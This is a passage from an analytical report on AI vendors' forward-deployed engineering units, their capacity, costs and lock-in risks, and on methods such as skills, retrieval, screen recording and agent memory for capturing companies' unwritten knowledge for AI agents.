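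Trials also reveal rules that nobody mentioned in the interviews. If the agent rejects an invoice because the supplier has quoted last year's order number, a clerk will correct the agent and explain that this supplier always quotes the old number. The engineers can save the correction as a new rule and add the invoice to the tests. In TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer*, Ethan Barnes describes the job as finding the undocumented processes, workarounds and unusual cases that determine whether a system can grow beyond a pilot. Barnes is head of engineering at Eranova, an automation company that uses such engineers.

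Some of what the engineers learn goes back to the vendor. In the Japanese project, the model kept making simple mistakes when converting one kind of code, so the engineers told OpenAI's researchers and asked for more training data on that kind of conversion. Jarvis's team reports the general weakness and leaves out the customer's exact problem. Microsoft promises that it won't use its customers' data to train models "in ways that commoditize what differentiates them in their industry", which doesn't rule out all training on that data.

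### Leaving

Jarvis wants his engineers to make themselves unnecessary. He reasons that if a customer needs them again for the same problem, they probably didn't solve it completely.

Amazon has published the fullest list of what its engineers leave behind. The customer gets the working system, the map of its data, technical documentation, instructions for running the system and handling faults, and trained employees who can take over. During the project, the customer's engineers first watch, then build alongside Amazon's, and finally run the system themselves. At the invoice company, a clerk would also need to learn to add a rule when a supplier changes its habits. Otherwise the agent's rules would start to go out of date as soon as the engineers left.

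Knowledge can be lost at this step too. An engineer who has sat with the clerks for six weeks knows things about the company that she has never written down, such as which manager's objections to take seriously. TechTarget advises buyers to formally require the transfer of knowledge rather than assume it will happen.

Vendors differ in how long they expect the work to take. Amazon's method allows 45 minutes to reach an idea, 45 hours for a prototype and 45 days for the engagement, according to Forrester. OpenAI usually sends one to five engineers for a period of a few months to several years, according to Zhao. Amazon mainly wants customers who are past the experimental stage, which may explain part of the difference, but 45 days is very little time for a company that still has to find its data.

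### The organisations founded in 2026

Between May and July 2026, four large vendors announced organisations for this work.

| Organisation | Announced | Money | Staff | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ode with Anthropic | 4 May | $1.5 billion | Undisclosed | Separate company, backed by Anthropic and investment firms |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | 11 May | Over $4 billion | About 200 in August | Majority-owned by OpenAI |
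| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | 30 June | $1 billion | "Thousands" planned | Part of Amazon |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | 2 July | $2.5 billion | 6,000 | Part of Microsoft |

Forrester adds up these sums and finds that vendors have committed roughly $9 billion to placing engineers inside their customers' companies. The total is correct, but it combines different kinds of spending. OpenAI's share is an initial investment in a new company, which will use part of it to buy other firms. Amazon's $1 billion also covers marketing funds, customer credits and money for partners, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Microsoft's share may not be new money.

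The Deployment Company has the most complex structure. OpenAI controls it, and its 19 partners are investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, led by the private equity firm TPG. The partners include McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini, which might otherwise have competed with it. The partners can also bring it customers, because the investment and consulting firms among them sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

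The company got its first staff, about 150 people, by agreeing to buy Tomoro, a consultancy that had built AI systems for the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios reported that this purchase would bring the company's staff to "hundreds" of forward-deployed engineers. Zhao adds that OpenAI planned to lend the company some of its own engineers, and that the company was still choosing its first customers and preferred those that already had long relationships with OpenAI.

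Investors in the company may expect a quick return. Huxiu's *万字解读FDE 为什么在中国是扯淡的* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI promised the private equity investors 17.5% a year for five years. On those terms, an investor who put in $100 million would receive about $188 million, or $224 million if the return compounds. The Deployment Company, or OpenAI itself, would have to pay that money even if engagements were slow.

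Anthropic's venture is for mid-sized organisations, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, that can't build such systems with their own staff. Anthropic founded it with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented it as a direct competitor to the big consulting firms, but Anthropic says those firms will go on leading the work for its largest customers.

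The venture took the name Ode with Anthropic in July. It grew out of Fractional AI, an AI services firm acquired in May, and Fractional's founders now run the venture (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). Engineers from Anthropic work alongside Fractional's former staff. The $1.5 billion figure comes from Forrester, since neither company stated a price for the venture in its announcement.

Amazon's unit, part of its cloud business AWS, charges a fixed price tied to results instead of billing by the hour, and Amazon plans to employ "thousands" of engineers in it. The size of a typical team is unclear, because Bensinger of Reuters reported that the unit would send "five to six pods" of engineers to customers, while Rijo cites a report of groups of five or six engineers. The National Football League, one of the first customers, had new products in use within weeks that let fans ask questions about football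 data. Such products probably depended less on unwritten office rules than an agent that pays invoices would.

Microsoft describes Frontier Company as a new operating business that will place 6,000 industry and engineering experts with customers. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reports that Frontier Company isn't a separate company and, according to sources, seems to be mostly a reorganisation of Microsoft's existing consulting units. The 6,000 include salespeople, and it is unclear whether the $2.5 billion is new money or consulting budget Microsoft had already committed. If Frontier Company mostly reorganises existing staff, customers will get much less new help than the announcement suggests.

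Google has relied more on partners and has committed $750 million to outside firms that install its products. It also hires its own forward-deployed engineers, but The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers* reports that Google says AI can automate some of their work.

OpenAI is also expanding its network of partner firms. *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* (Haranas, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had recruited five senior executives from those two companies over the previous several months to help with this. OpenAI had already put $150 million into the network, which includes Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture. Jarvis told Ojstersek that OpenAI means to keep its original engineering team fairly small, so that the team can concentrate on learning from customers, while the Deployment Company grows.

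### How many engineers are vendors hiring?

Adverts for forward-deployed engineers on the jobs site Indeed rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 in April 2026, according to Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026), which cites Business Insider. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports figures from the labour-market data firm Lightcast showing more than 11 times as many adverts for the role in January to August 2026 as in the same months of 2025, while adverts for all technology jobs grew by 13%. It also reports a median advertised salary of more than $188,000 for the role, compared with about $145,000 for an ordinary software engineer.

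The percentages are large partly because the starting number was tiny. An increase of about 4,700 adverts is substantial for one occupation but small for an economy in which OpenAI alone says more than a million businesses use its products. There may also be fewer hires than adverts. A company may post the same job in several cities, or leave it open for months because few people can both write production software and get a reluctant finance department to talk to them.

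The job title is the biggest weakness in the data. a16z uses the phrase "title arbitrage" for creating a title to give a role new standing, as it thinks Palantir did in 2011. A company that copies this raises the count even if it does no more of the work. The count also includes Deloitte's consultants, who don't work for the vendor whose product they install. Advertising-technology firms use the title too. PubMatic offered $200,000 to $300,000 in April 2026 for someone to build agents and connect them to data, and Adverity offered £65,000 to £90,000 in October for an engineer in London to support the launch of an AI product.

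The salary comparison has a similar problem. AI developers pay unusually well for many jobs, and some of Anthropic's forward-deployed roles reach $400,000. If these companies account for a larger share of adverts for forward-deployed engineers than of adverts for software engineers in general, the median salary for forward-deployed engineers would be higher even if each company paid both groups the same.

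## Can sending specialists work for most companies?

People who can fit an AI agent to a company's work are scarce, and even the largest vendors have only a few thousand to send out. Businesses faced a similar shortage when computers were new. *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning* (1992), a study of business computing by the sociologist Paul Attewell, describes how they overcame it.

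Attewell thought lack of know-how slowed the spread of complex technologies more than lack of news about them. The usual explanation at the time was that firms in close touch with existing users adopted a technology first because they heard about it first. But a manager could learn from one magazine article that a computer can run a payroll, while her firm might need years of practice to do it reliably. Firms therefore put off adopting a complex technology until they knew enough to operate it. In the meantime, service bureaus ran other firms' payrolls on their own machines, and consultants helped firms that wanted to start. These specialists and simpler computers gradually made it easier for firms to do the work themselves, and more of them brought it in-house.

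If AI follows the same course, most companies will first get agents through outsiders, then run their own once the tools are simple enough. Outsiders also learn faster than any one customer. A fault that a company would see once in ten years comes up about ten times a year for a vendor with 100 such customers.

But Attewell was writing about know-how that is much the same everywhere, whereas the rule about phoning the finance director applies at only one company. Experience may teach an engineer to ask about such rules, but she still has to ask each new customer.

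A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a vendor's first engagement takes 30 person-months, of which 20 go on building and testing the system and 10 on learning how the company works and getting access to its data. Suppose also that the building work falls by 20% each time the vendor's total number of engagements doubles, which is the classic figure from aircraft manufacturing, while the other 10 months don't change. After about 1,000 engagements, or ten doublings, one takes:

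20 × 0.8¹⁰ + 10 ≈ 2.1 + 10 = 12.1 person-months

The work has fallen by 60%, but further practice can save only another two months. After that, the amount of work depends almost entirely on how hard it is to learn about each company.

### How many companies could the specialists reach?

Microsoft says it will place 6,000 experts with customers. If they all worked in teams of five and each team completed two six-month engagements a year, the number of engagements would be:

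6,000 ÷ 5 × 2 = 2,400 a year

The Census Bureau counts about six million American firms with employees. In Allen's breakdown, 0.9% of firms have 250 or more workers, which makes about 54,000 large firms. The table shows how long specialists would take to reach them all under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Engagements a year | Years to reach 54,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 specialists, teams of five, six months | 2,400 | 22.5 |
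| 12,000 specialists, teams of five, six months | 4,800 | 11 |
| 6,000 specialists, teams of six, 45 days | 8,000 | 7 |
| 6,000 specialists, teams of five, six months, four engagements per firm | 2,400 | 90 |

The third row uses Amazon's figures of five or six engineers for about 45 days (Quartz, 2026) and assumes that teams go straight from one customer to the next. The last row may be the most realistic for a big company, because an engagement usually covers only a few workflows. All four rows overestimate Microsoft's capacity, because its 6,000 people include salespeople.

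Smaller vendors have much less capacity. Ode, Anthropic's venture for mid-sized companies, has about 160 engineers, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites the Wall Street Journal. They could complete 64 engagements a year under the assumptions in the first row. The investment firm Blackstone, one of Ode's founders, owns stakes in 275 companies, so Ode would need more than four years to complete one engagement with each.

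Funding also limits how many companies specialists can reach. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates that AI companies committed $9.75 billion over 12 months (*The $10B FDE Boom*, 2026). Activant Capital's *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026) uses a cost of $400,000 a year for one engineer, including overheads. At that price, five engineers for six months cost $1 million, so $9.75 billion would pay for 9,750 engagements, or fewer than one for every five large American firms. Customers' fees could pay for more engagements, but some of the $9.75 billion will be spent on things other than engineers.

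Consultancies could add far more people than the vendors can hire. Tunguz compares the $9.75 billion with what Accenture spends on providing its services, which was $47.45 billion in its 2025 financial year alone. Microsoft's partners for this work already include Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC. Their staff would have to learn to build agents first, and many would learn on a customer's project.

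Hiring will add some capacity. Employers created only about 9,000 forward-deployed engineer roles worldwide between 2023 and 2025, according to a LinkedIn report cited in *Artificial Intelligencer*, a Reuters newsletter reposted by iTiger. In the first nine months of 2026, American employers posted more than 7,300 adverts for these engineers, according to *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026). If every advert led to one hire, the new engineers could complete about 2,900 six-month engagements a year.

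Sending specialists would not help most small firms. A $1 million engagement at a firm with 20 employees would cost $50,000 per employee, which agents are unlikely to earn back by answering emails and sending invoices. AWS describes the customers as "strategic enterprise customers" in an advertisement for a senior engineer. But firms with 250 or more workers account for 56% of American jobs in Allen's breakdown. Specialists could therefore change how most American employees work while reaching fewer than 1% of companies.

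### Does the work turn into a product?

These limits would matter less if only the early customers needed specialists. *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)* (Neely, 2026) describes two possibilities. Embedded teams may solve the early problems of fitting AI into companies, after which standard products replace them. Or every serious deployment may need its own engineers, in which case AI is partly a services business and will grow only as fast as vendors can find people.

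Palantir is the best test because it has been sending engineers to customers the longest. Until 2016, it had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying customers, was about 72% in 2018 and 67% in 2019, according to Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020). Those margins are typical of a software company, but sales and marketing used up nearly all of the remaining revenue, and Palantir lost money every year. Work that a vendor does free to win a contract usually counts as a sales cost, so a company that does a lot of it can still have the gross margin of a software company.

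Palantir's margins then improved fast. Turck concluded in *Quick S-1 Teardown*, from the prospectus for the company's 2020 stock-market listing, that it had been moving from services towards software for a couple of years. Palantir told investors that year that the time customers needed to start using its products had "fallen sharply" (Business Wire). In the third quarter of 2020, it had 56% of its revenue left even after sales costs (StatementDog's transcript of the results call). Its operating margin, which also counts other running costs, was 51% in the third quarter of 2025 (Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*). A year later it was about 62%, or $1.43 billion on revenue of $2.31 billion (24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026*, 2026). These later figures are "adjusted" to leave out employees' pay in shares, so part of the improvement since 2019 comes from the change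 of measure.

High margins could also mean that Palantir charges a lot for its engineers. Mohanty and Panda (2025) report that its 911 customers paid an average of $1.3 million each in the third quarter of 2025, or about $5.2 million a year. Palantir's adjusted gross margin was 84%, so direct costs were about $830,000 a year per customer. Even if all of that went on engineers at $400,000 each, it would pay for only two. This may undercount the engineers, because Palantir pays them partly in shares or counts them as a sales cost. Still, it suggests that a typical customer does not have a large permanent team.

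Palantir's history therefore supports the view that custom work can become a product, but it is much weaker evidence that this can happen for most companies. More than twenty years after its founding in 2003, Palantir had fewer than a thousand customers, each paying more than most firms could afford.

Activant Capital objects that AI developers send engineers for a different reason than Palantir did. Palantir used unprofitable custom work to find out what its product should be. OpenAI and Anthropic already have a product, and their engineers get customers to use more of it. Activant imagines an engineer who costs $400,000 a year and brings in $5 million of model use, at a margin of 50–70%. The developer would make at least $2.5 million on that use, so it would have little need to reduce the engineering labour.

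By the same figures, a model developer that gave a customer a $1 million engagement for free would need to sell between $1.4 million and $2 million of extra model use to recover the cost. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, where programmers had no spending limit, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per programmer a month. At that rate, a customer would need between 140 and 195 programmers to use that much in a year. An insurer with 30 claims clerks would probably have to pay for the engineers itself.

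Vendors intend to reuse the work their specialists do. Google tells applicants for one of its engineering roles that they will turn recurring patterns into reusable modules or product features. Amazon says each project builds up knowledge for the customer's next one. That would make later projects at the same company cheaper but do little for companies still waiting for their first.

Upkeep could also take much of the specialists' time. The National Academies' *People and Technology in the Workplace* (1991) argued from research on office computing that implementation never ends while the technology is advancing rapidly, and that a workplace whose routines stay fixed has probably failed to use it well. AI developers replace their models every few months, and companies also change suppliers, managers and rules. Suppose each finished system needs a tenth of an engagement's work every year. Vendors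 with capacity for 2,400 engagements a year would need all their specialists for upkeep once they had 24,000 customers, and could take on nobody new. Most of the 54,000 large firms would still be waiting. Training customers to maintain their own systems may therefore matter as much as building the systems quickly.

### Dependence on the vendor

A company that lets a vendor redesign its work may find it hard to leave. If the company's own programmers connect a model to one application, the company can switch vendors at the next renewal. Activant Capital argues that switching costs far more after a vendor's team has spent eighteen months building custom code into the company's main processes. Tunguz describes this difficulty as an advantage for the vendor, because managers won't want to retrain staff who have learned one developer's tools.

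Lane Shelton, an adviser at the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, expects Microsoft to treat free deployment as the cost of winning customers and to earn the money back from their use of its AI services. He warns that an embedded engineer's design is "Microsoft's roadmap being installed as your architecture" (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’*).

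A vendor that charges for use also has an incentive to design systems that use more computing. Its engineers might have three agents discuss every invoice when a list of suppliers and a simple rule would handle most of them. Amazon charges for results instead of hours, which removes the incentive to prolong a project, but the finished system runs in the customer's Amazon account, and the customer keeps paying for the computing it uses.

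Microsoft says its customers can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so they don't have to depend on one. This makes it easier for customers to replace a model but not to replace Microsoft, whose platform connects the models to their data. Activant advises buyers to pay extra for software that works with any model, although they can come to depend on that software's supplier too.

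The company also needs to know who owns what the engineers have learned. Contracts can settle this for anything written down. In the terms it supplied to the British government's digital marketplace, Palantir (2026) counts the "business logic" that a customer provides or creates in its service as the customer's data, and does not claim to own it. So if a clerk enters the rule about the contractor, her employer owns it.

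Contracts have less control over what engineers remember. An engineer who has spent six months learning how a wholesaler decides which customers to chase for payment can't forget it when she moves on to a rival. Even if she never mentions the first wholesaler, she may ask the second one better questions. Attewell's specialists were valuable because they brought each customer the lessons of earlier ones. A company that wants experienced engineers can't reasonably expect them to take nothing away, though it can forbid them to disclose its prices or work for a named competitor.

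Tunguz goes further and says that what engineers see of customers' private processes "flows back into model tuning", but offers no evidence. OpenAI and Microsoft say they limit what they take from customers' projects, but customers can't easily check that.

A company can check how dependent it has become on the developer that sent the engineers. Before they leave, it could ask for the rules, corrections and test cases in ordinary files, then run the tests with another developer's model. If that model gets 95% of old invoices right and the current one gets 97%, the company can threaten to switch. If the other model gets only 60% right, the company can find out what is missing while the engineers are still there.

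### Do the engagements work?

Most published results come from vendors, or from customers whom vendors chose to publicise. Amazon says that engineers from an earlier unit helped the taxi company Lyft resolve drivers' support problems 87% faster. Palantir reported in 2020 that an energy company had saved $57 million within weeks of starting to use its software. These results may be accurate, but they don't cover the engagements that vendors didn't publicise, or show what the customers could have done alone. Uber, for example, reported large savings after sending its own engineers to sit with its staff.

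*The GenAI Divide*, a non-vendor report by Challapally and colleagues, found that about two thirds of AI tools built with an outside partner reached regular use at the organisations interviewed, compared with about a third of those built in-house. The sample was small. An outside partner could also be an ordinary software supplier that never sent anyone to the customer's office, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of embedded specialists.

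In the third quarter of 2025, Palantir's existing customers were paying about a third more than a year earlier (its net dollar retention was 134%). That suggests they found what they bought useful, but it could partly reflect dependence, since customers that can't leave may pay more too.

Francessca Vasquez, who runs the Amazon unit, told reporters that the key measure of success is how fast customers build new things or gain new technical skills. But a system that is built quickly can still be expensive to check, or stop working properly three months after the engineers leave.

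The shortage of engineers would allow a fair test of whether sending them works. Ode's chief executive calls its list of potential customers immense, so many of them will have to wait. If a vendor chose by lottery which waiting customers to help first, researchers could compare the companies that got engineers with those still waiting. A year after the engineers left, the researchers could check whether people still used the agent, how much it had saved after accounting for time spent checking its work, and whether staff had managed to change a rule without calling the vendor.

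### Could AI do the specialists' work?

In August 2026, The Information reported Google's claim that AI can automate some of this work, under a headline that left out the word "some". On 14 August, Google was advertising for a forward-deployed engineer at $262,000 to $364,000 a year plus shares (Google, 2026). The advertisement is consistent with the claim, since a company can automate part of a job and still need people for the rest.

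Amazon says agents speed up every stage of its own unit's deployments while engineers check and guide them, and that this cuts the time from months to days. Its announcement includes no comparison of similar projects with and without agents. An engagement still takes five or six people about 45 days, which suggests the claim applies only to parts of the work.

The evidence that AI speeds up programming is better. He and his colleagues estimated that AI accounted for a 46% increase in code changes at the company they studied. If the engineers in the earlier example could build 46% faster, the 20 person-months of building would fall to about 14, and the whole engagement from 30 to about 24. The 6,000 specialists could then complete about 3,000 engagements a year instead of 2,400. If agents did all the building instantly, each engagement would still take 10 person-months, and the specialists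 could complete 7,200 a year. At that rate, they would need seven and a half years to visit every large American firm once.

To go faster than that, agents would have to take over some of the work in the other 10 months. An agent can already read a database and draft a description of each column. It would have more trouble persuading the team that controls the database to grant access, or getting a clerk to mention a phone call she has never thought of as a rule.

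## Can a company's unwritten knowledge be captured for agents?

A company that wants its invoicing agent to know about the call to the finance director could interview the clerk, search her old emails, record her screen, or let the agent make the mistake and save her correction. These methods capture different kinds of knowledge. The rule about the call doesn't appear in the payment records, but the senior clerk's ability to spot padded repair bills shows in the years of bills she questioned or approved.

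| Method | What it can reach | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing staff | Facts and rules that people can state | Anything nobody thinks to ask about |
| Writing instruction files | Procedures, definitions and known exceptions | Changes since someone wrote the file |
| Searching documents and messages | Anything someone has written down | Which of several conflicting documents applies |
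| Training a model on past work | Judgement that shows in many examples | Reasons, rare cases and steps outside the record |
| Recording screens | Steps and workarounds on a computer | Phone calls, conversations and motives |
| Giving the agent a memory | Corrections it has received | Mistakes nobody noticed |

### Asking the staff

Vendors' engineers already interview a customer's employees, but an AI interviewer would cost much less. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) tested one in simulated companies. Simulated employees each knew part of the description of a database table. An agent questioned them one at a time and used each answer to decide what to do next. It recovered 94.9% of the information, often without reaching the employee the information originally came from.

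The agent was good at piecing together something that many people half knew. But it knew what it was looking for, and the simulated employees had no deadlines and nothing to lose by answering. An interviewer in the accounts department wouldn't know to ask about a rule involving the finance director. Questions about particular cases might work better. The interviewer could go through last year's payments, notice that one contractor always waited a day longer than the others, and ask the clerk why.

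Lack of time is a large part of the problem in real companies. *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes an AI system for sharing knowledge among colleagues, argues that most tacit knowledge goes unshared without anyone meaning to hide it. People are too busy to explain what they know, and remote workers have fewer of the casual conversations in which they might mention it. An AI that asked the clerk one short question at a quiet moment would help, provided she wanted to answer.

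### Instruction files

Someone then has to put the answers where the agent will use them. In 2026 companies often do this with skills. Each skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and sometimes programs, templates or worked examples. The agent opens the folder when a job seems to call for it. On its product page, *Teach Claude your way of working*, Anthropic invites companies to package their "institutional knowledge" as skills.

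The largest test of skills, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist more than an hour. Each combination attempted every task with and without suitable skills. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. It rose from 19.1% to 33.3% in finance and economics, and from 40.5% to 53.0% in office work.

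Skills of standard length raised the agents' success rate by 21.5 percentage points, while comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. On 13 tasks the agents did worse with skills, typically because a skill prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simpler one would have worked. A company that gives its agent the entire procedure manual may therefore gain little.

The skills in this test came from public collections or contributors' own experience and contained the expertise of a field, such as how to process a certain kind of scientific data. The results show that agents can use a well-written procedure, but not that anyone can get one out of a company's staff.

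A test inside Anthropic comes closer. *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about the business. To count active users, for example, the agent has to know which actions make a user "active" and whether to exclude fraudulent accounts. Claude answered at most 21% of the test questions correctly without skills and about 95% with them.

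That gain is much larger than on SkillsBench, and the knowledge was specific to one company. But Anthropic sells Claude and wrote both the questions and the skills. It also made each department reach a pass mark, initially about 90%, before announcing the agent to its staff. Departments presumably corrected their skills until they passed, so the final scores may overstate how well the agent handles new questions.

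Not all the added knowledge was tacit, either. Much of it concerned which of several similar tables to use. Anthropic also reduced the number of tables so that each term had a single approved definition, which meant someone had to choose one when two departments had defined a term differently.

Companies would save a lot of work if agents could write these files themselves, but the results are mixed. Anthropic had a model generate definitions from raw tables and old queries. The definitions looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities the company was trying to remove, and accuracy was lower than with a smaller set curated by people. Li and colleagues found that agents that wrote their own skills before starting a task scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents with no skills.

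*Skill∞* (2026) improved skills automatically from a generic starting point. They reached 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people and 45.5% with no skills. However, every SkillsBench task comes with a program that marks the answer, so it is easy to tell whether a revised skill is better than the last. Companies seldom have a program that can check whether an agent followed an unwritten rule, such as waiting for a phone call before processing a contractor's invoice.

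### Finding the right file

Agents also have to find the right skill among many. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated 84 of the SkillsBench tasks while making the skills harder to find. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The right skills, and an order to read them | 55.4% |
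| The right skills, to read if it chose | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search through 34,000 skills that included the right ones | 40.1% |
| A search through 34,000 skills without the right ones | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

About three quarters of the benefit disappeared when the agent had to search for the skills, even though the right ones were available. Two weaker models did slightly worse when they searched through general skills than when they had no skills, perhaps because they followed irrelevant advice.

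Liu and colleagues also object that the skills in the original test nearly gave away the answers. For a task about counting flood days, the skills supplied the exact data source and the code for detecting a flood. Li and colleagues say they rejected skills that contained solutions to particular tasks. The dispute matters for judging what agents can do in general, but it matters less for a company, because a company wants its skills to spell out its own procedures as exactly as possible.

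Most companies would have far fewer than 34,000 skills. Yahoo had 87 when Bakal, who works there, surveyed 67 of its engineers. They estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. That is encouraging, but nobody timed their work, and people can badly misjudge how much time they save.

### Searching what the company already has

Instead of writing its knowledge down, a company could let its agent search old documents and messages, which is called retrieval. The search would cover the chat threads and notes that Avini and Trez call tacit knowledge. They object that retrieval is only as good as the material it searches. An email archive might contain the announcement of a new head of operations, but also hundreds of approvals signed by people who no longer have the authority to give them.

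Anthropic tested whether a record of past work would be enough by letting Claude search thousands of files of queries from the company's analysts and dashboards. It checked that Claude read the files before answering. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions Claude got wrong, but Claude was no more likely to correct its mistakes on those questions than on the rest. It couldn't identify which old query fitted the new question. The files became useful only after Anthropic distilled them into short reference documents on each subject.

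Software is easier to learn from because the code determines what the system does. In April 2026 Meta (2026) described how more than 50 specialised AI agents had read over 4,100 files from one of its data-processing systems. For each part, the agents answered five questions, including what usually breaks and what else depends on it. They produced 59 guides of 25 to 35 lines and found more than 50 patterns that, according to Meta, nobody had written down. For example, dozens of values were labelled "deprecated", which would normally lead a programmer to delete them, but older data still depended on them.

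In a preliminary test on six tasks, agents with the guides took about 40% fewer steps. Meta doesn't compare how many tasks agents got right with and without the guides, and fewer steps don't necessarily mean more correct results. Bakal cites one study in which similar guides cut agents' running time by 28%, and another in which they lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20%. Meta attributes the worse result to testing on famous public programs, which the models already knew from training, so the guides only added clutter. That explanation is plausible, but Meta's six tasks are too few to show whether it is right.

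An accounts department has no equivalent of the code, which held evidence of why the deprecated values mattered.

### Learning from the best workers

The best evidence that software can pick up knowledge nobody has put into words comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms. They tested a tool built on GPT-3, a much older model than today's, that suggested replies while support workers chatted with customers. The workers decided whether to use each suggestion, so the study doesn't show how well an agent would do the job alone.

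The tool's developer had trained the model on past chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took, and had given more weight to chats by top performers. The model could learn when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer from examples of people doing it well, so nobody had to explain these skills. The tool also linked to the company's technical documents.

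The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Workers first needed a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team started in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each worker's results changed after they got the tool with how results changed over the same period among workers who didn't yet have it. Their data covered 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 got the tool.

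Workers with the tool solved 15% more problems an hour, up from about 2.0 to 2.3, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. Managers decided who got the tool first, so they could have favoured workers who were about to improve anyway. But the estimated gain rose from 0.30 to about 0.55 problems an hour when the researchers used the date the tool first reached a worker's team, office and employer.

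The tool mostly helped less skilled and newer workers. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a small decline in quality. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

This pattern fits the idea that the tool passed on the habits of the best workers, who had little to gain from their own advice. The text of the chats supports that explanation. Among workers with the tool, the similarity between high- and low-skilled workers' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning, and the low-skilled workers changed their writing more. Some of this could be because customers' questions changed.

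Workers also seem to have learned from the tool instead of just copying it. When it broke down, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. This was true of people who had followed its suggestions closely, but not of those who had mostly ignored them. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

Customer support suits this method unusually well. A chat contains the customer's problem, everything the worker said about it and often the result, so the model had a record of nearly the whole job. A payment record contains much less and often doesn't show whether the decision was right.

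The method also needs plenty of examples. With the tool, workers finished chats about 10% faster on the most common topics, 14% faster on moderately rare ones, and 11% faster on the rarest. The tool made no suggestion when it had too few examples of a topic. An exception that comes up once a year would give a model almost no examples to learn from.

An agent acting alone would also have no worker to screen out bad suggestions. On average, the workers followed only 38% of the suggestions. Some of the rest may have been good, but an agent would have sent every suggestion.

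### Recording employees at their screens

Screen recordings could fill some of the gaps in a company's records. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would install software on its American employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. It calls the programme the Model Capability Initiative, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*, which cites Reuters.

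Meta mainly wants to teach its models how people use computers in general. It told staff that agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Another company could collect the same kind of recording to capture its own procedures. It might learn, for example, that clerks copy every order number into a private spreadsheet because the official system loses them.

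But a recording of the accounts clerk would show her opening the contractor's invoice, apparently doing nothing for six minutes, and then approving the payment. An agent trained on it might copy the wait without learning the reason for it. The recording would be more useful in an interview, where somebody could ask her what she was doing in that time.

More than 1,500 Meta employees signed a petition against the programme, and by early June the company had told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubts that Meta will grant every request. Employees might well pause the recording when they handle confidential or awkward cases, so it would miss the cases most likely to depend on unwritten rules.

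### Letting the agent remember

Agents can also collect knowledge as they work by saving the corrections they receive, so employees don't have to set aside time to explain their jobs. At Anthropic, a separate agent checks staff message channels every few hours for phrases such as "that's the wrong table". It drafts a one-line change to the relevant reference document and sends it to the employee responsible for that subject, who can accept or reject it.

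Learning from corrections only works when someone notices the mistake. Anthropic says it has no robust solution for answers that are wrong but plausible enough for people to use without objection. Having another agent challenge each answer improved accuracy on its test questions by 6%, but made answers take 72% longer. If the accounts agent pays a padded bill and nobody complains, it may even record the payment in its memory as a success.

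The agent, or whoever supervises it, must also decide what to remember. *SkillOS* (2026) trained a small model to manage a collection of skills drawn from an agent's experience. The agent succeeded at 61.2% of a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 55.7% using the best rival memory method. This shows that agents can get better at choosing what to keep, but the tasks didn't include disagreements within a company, such as two departments disagreeing about when to pay suppliers.

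Patel, who doubts that notes can replace experience, wants models whose weights change as they work. The customer-support model was trained partly on the company's own chats, but its developer updated it only occasionally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers who received a later version gained about as much in their first month as workers who had received an earlier one, so the extra data made no obvious difference, at least over the few months of the study.

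### Leaving the knowledge in people

A company could also leave the knowledge unwritten and have the people who know it direct the agent. The clerk herself would call the finance director and then tell the agent to pay.

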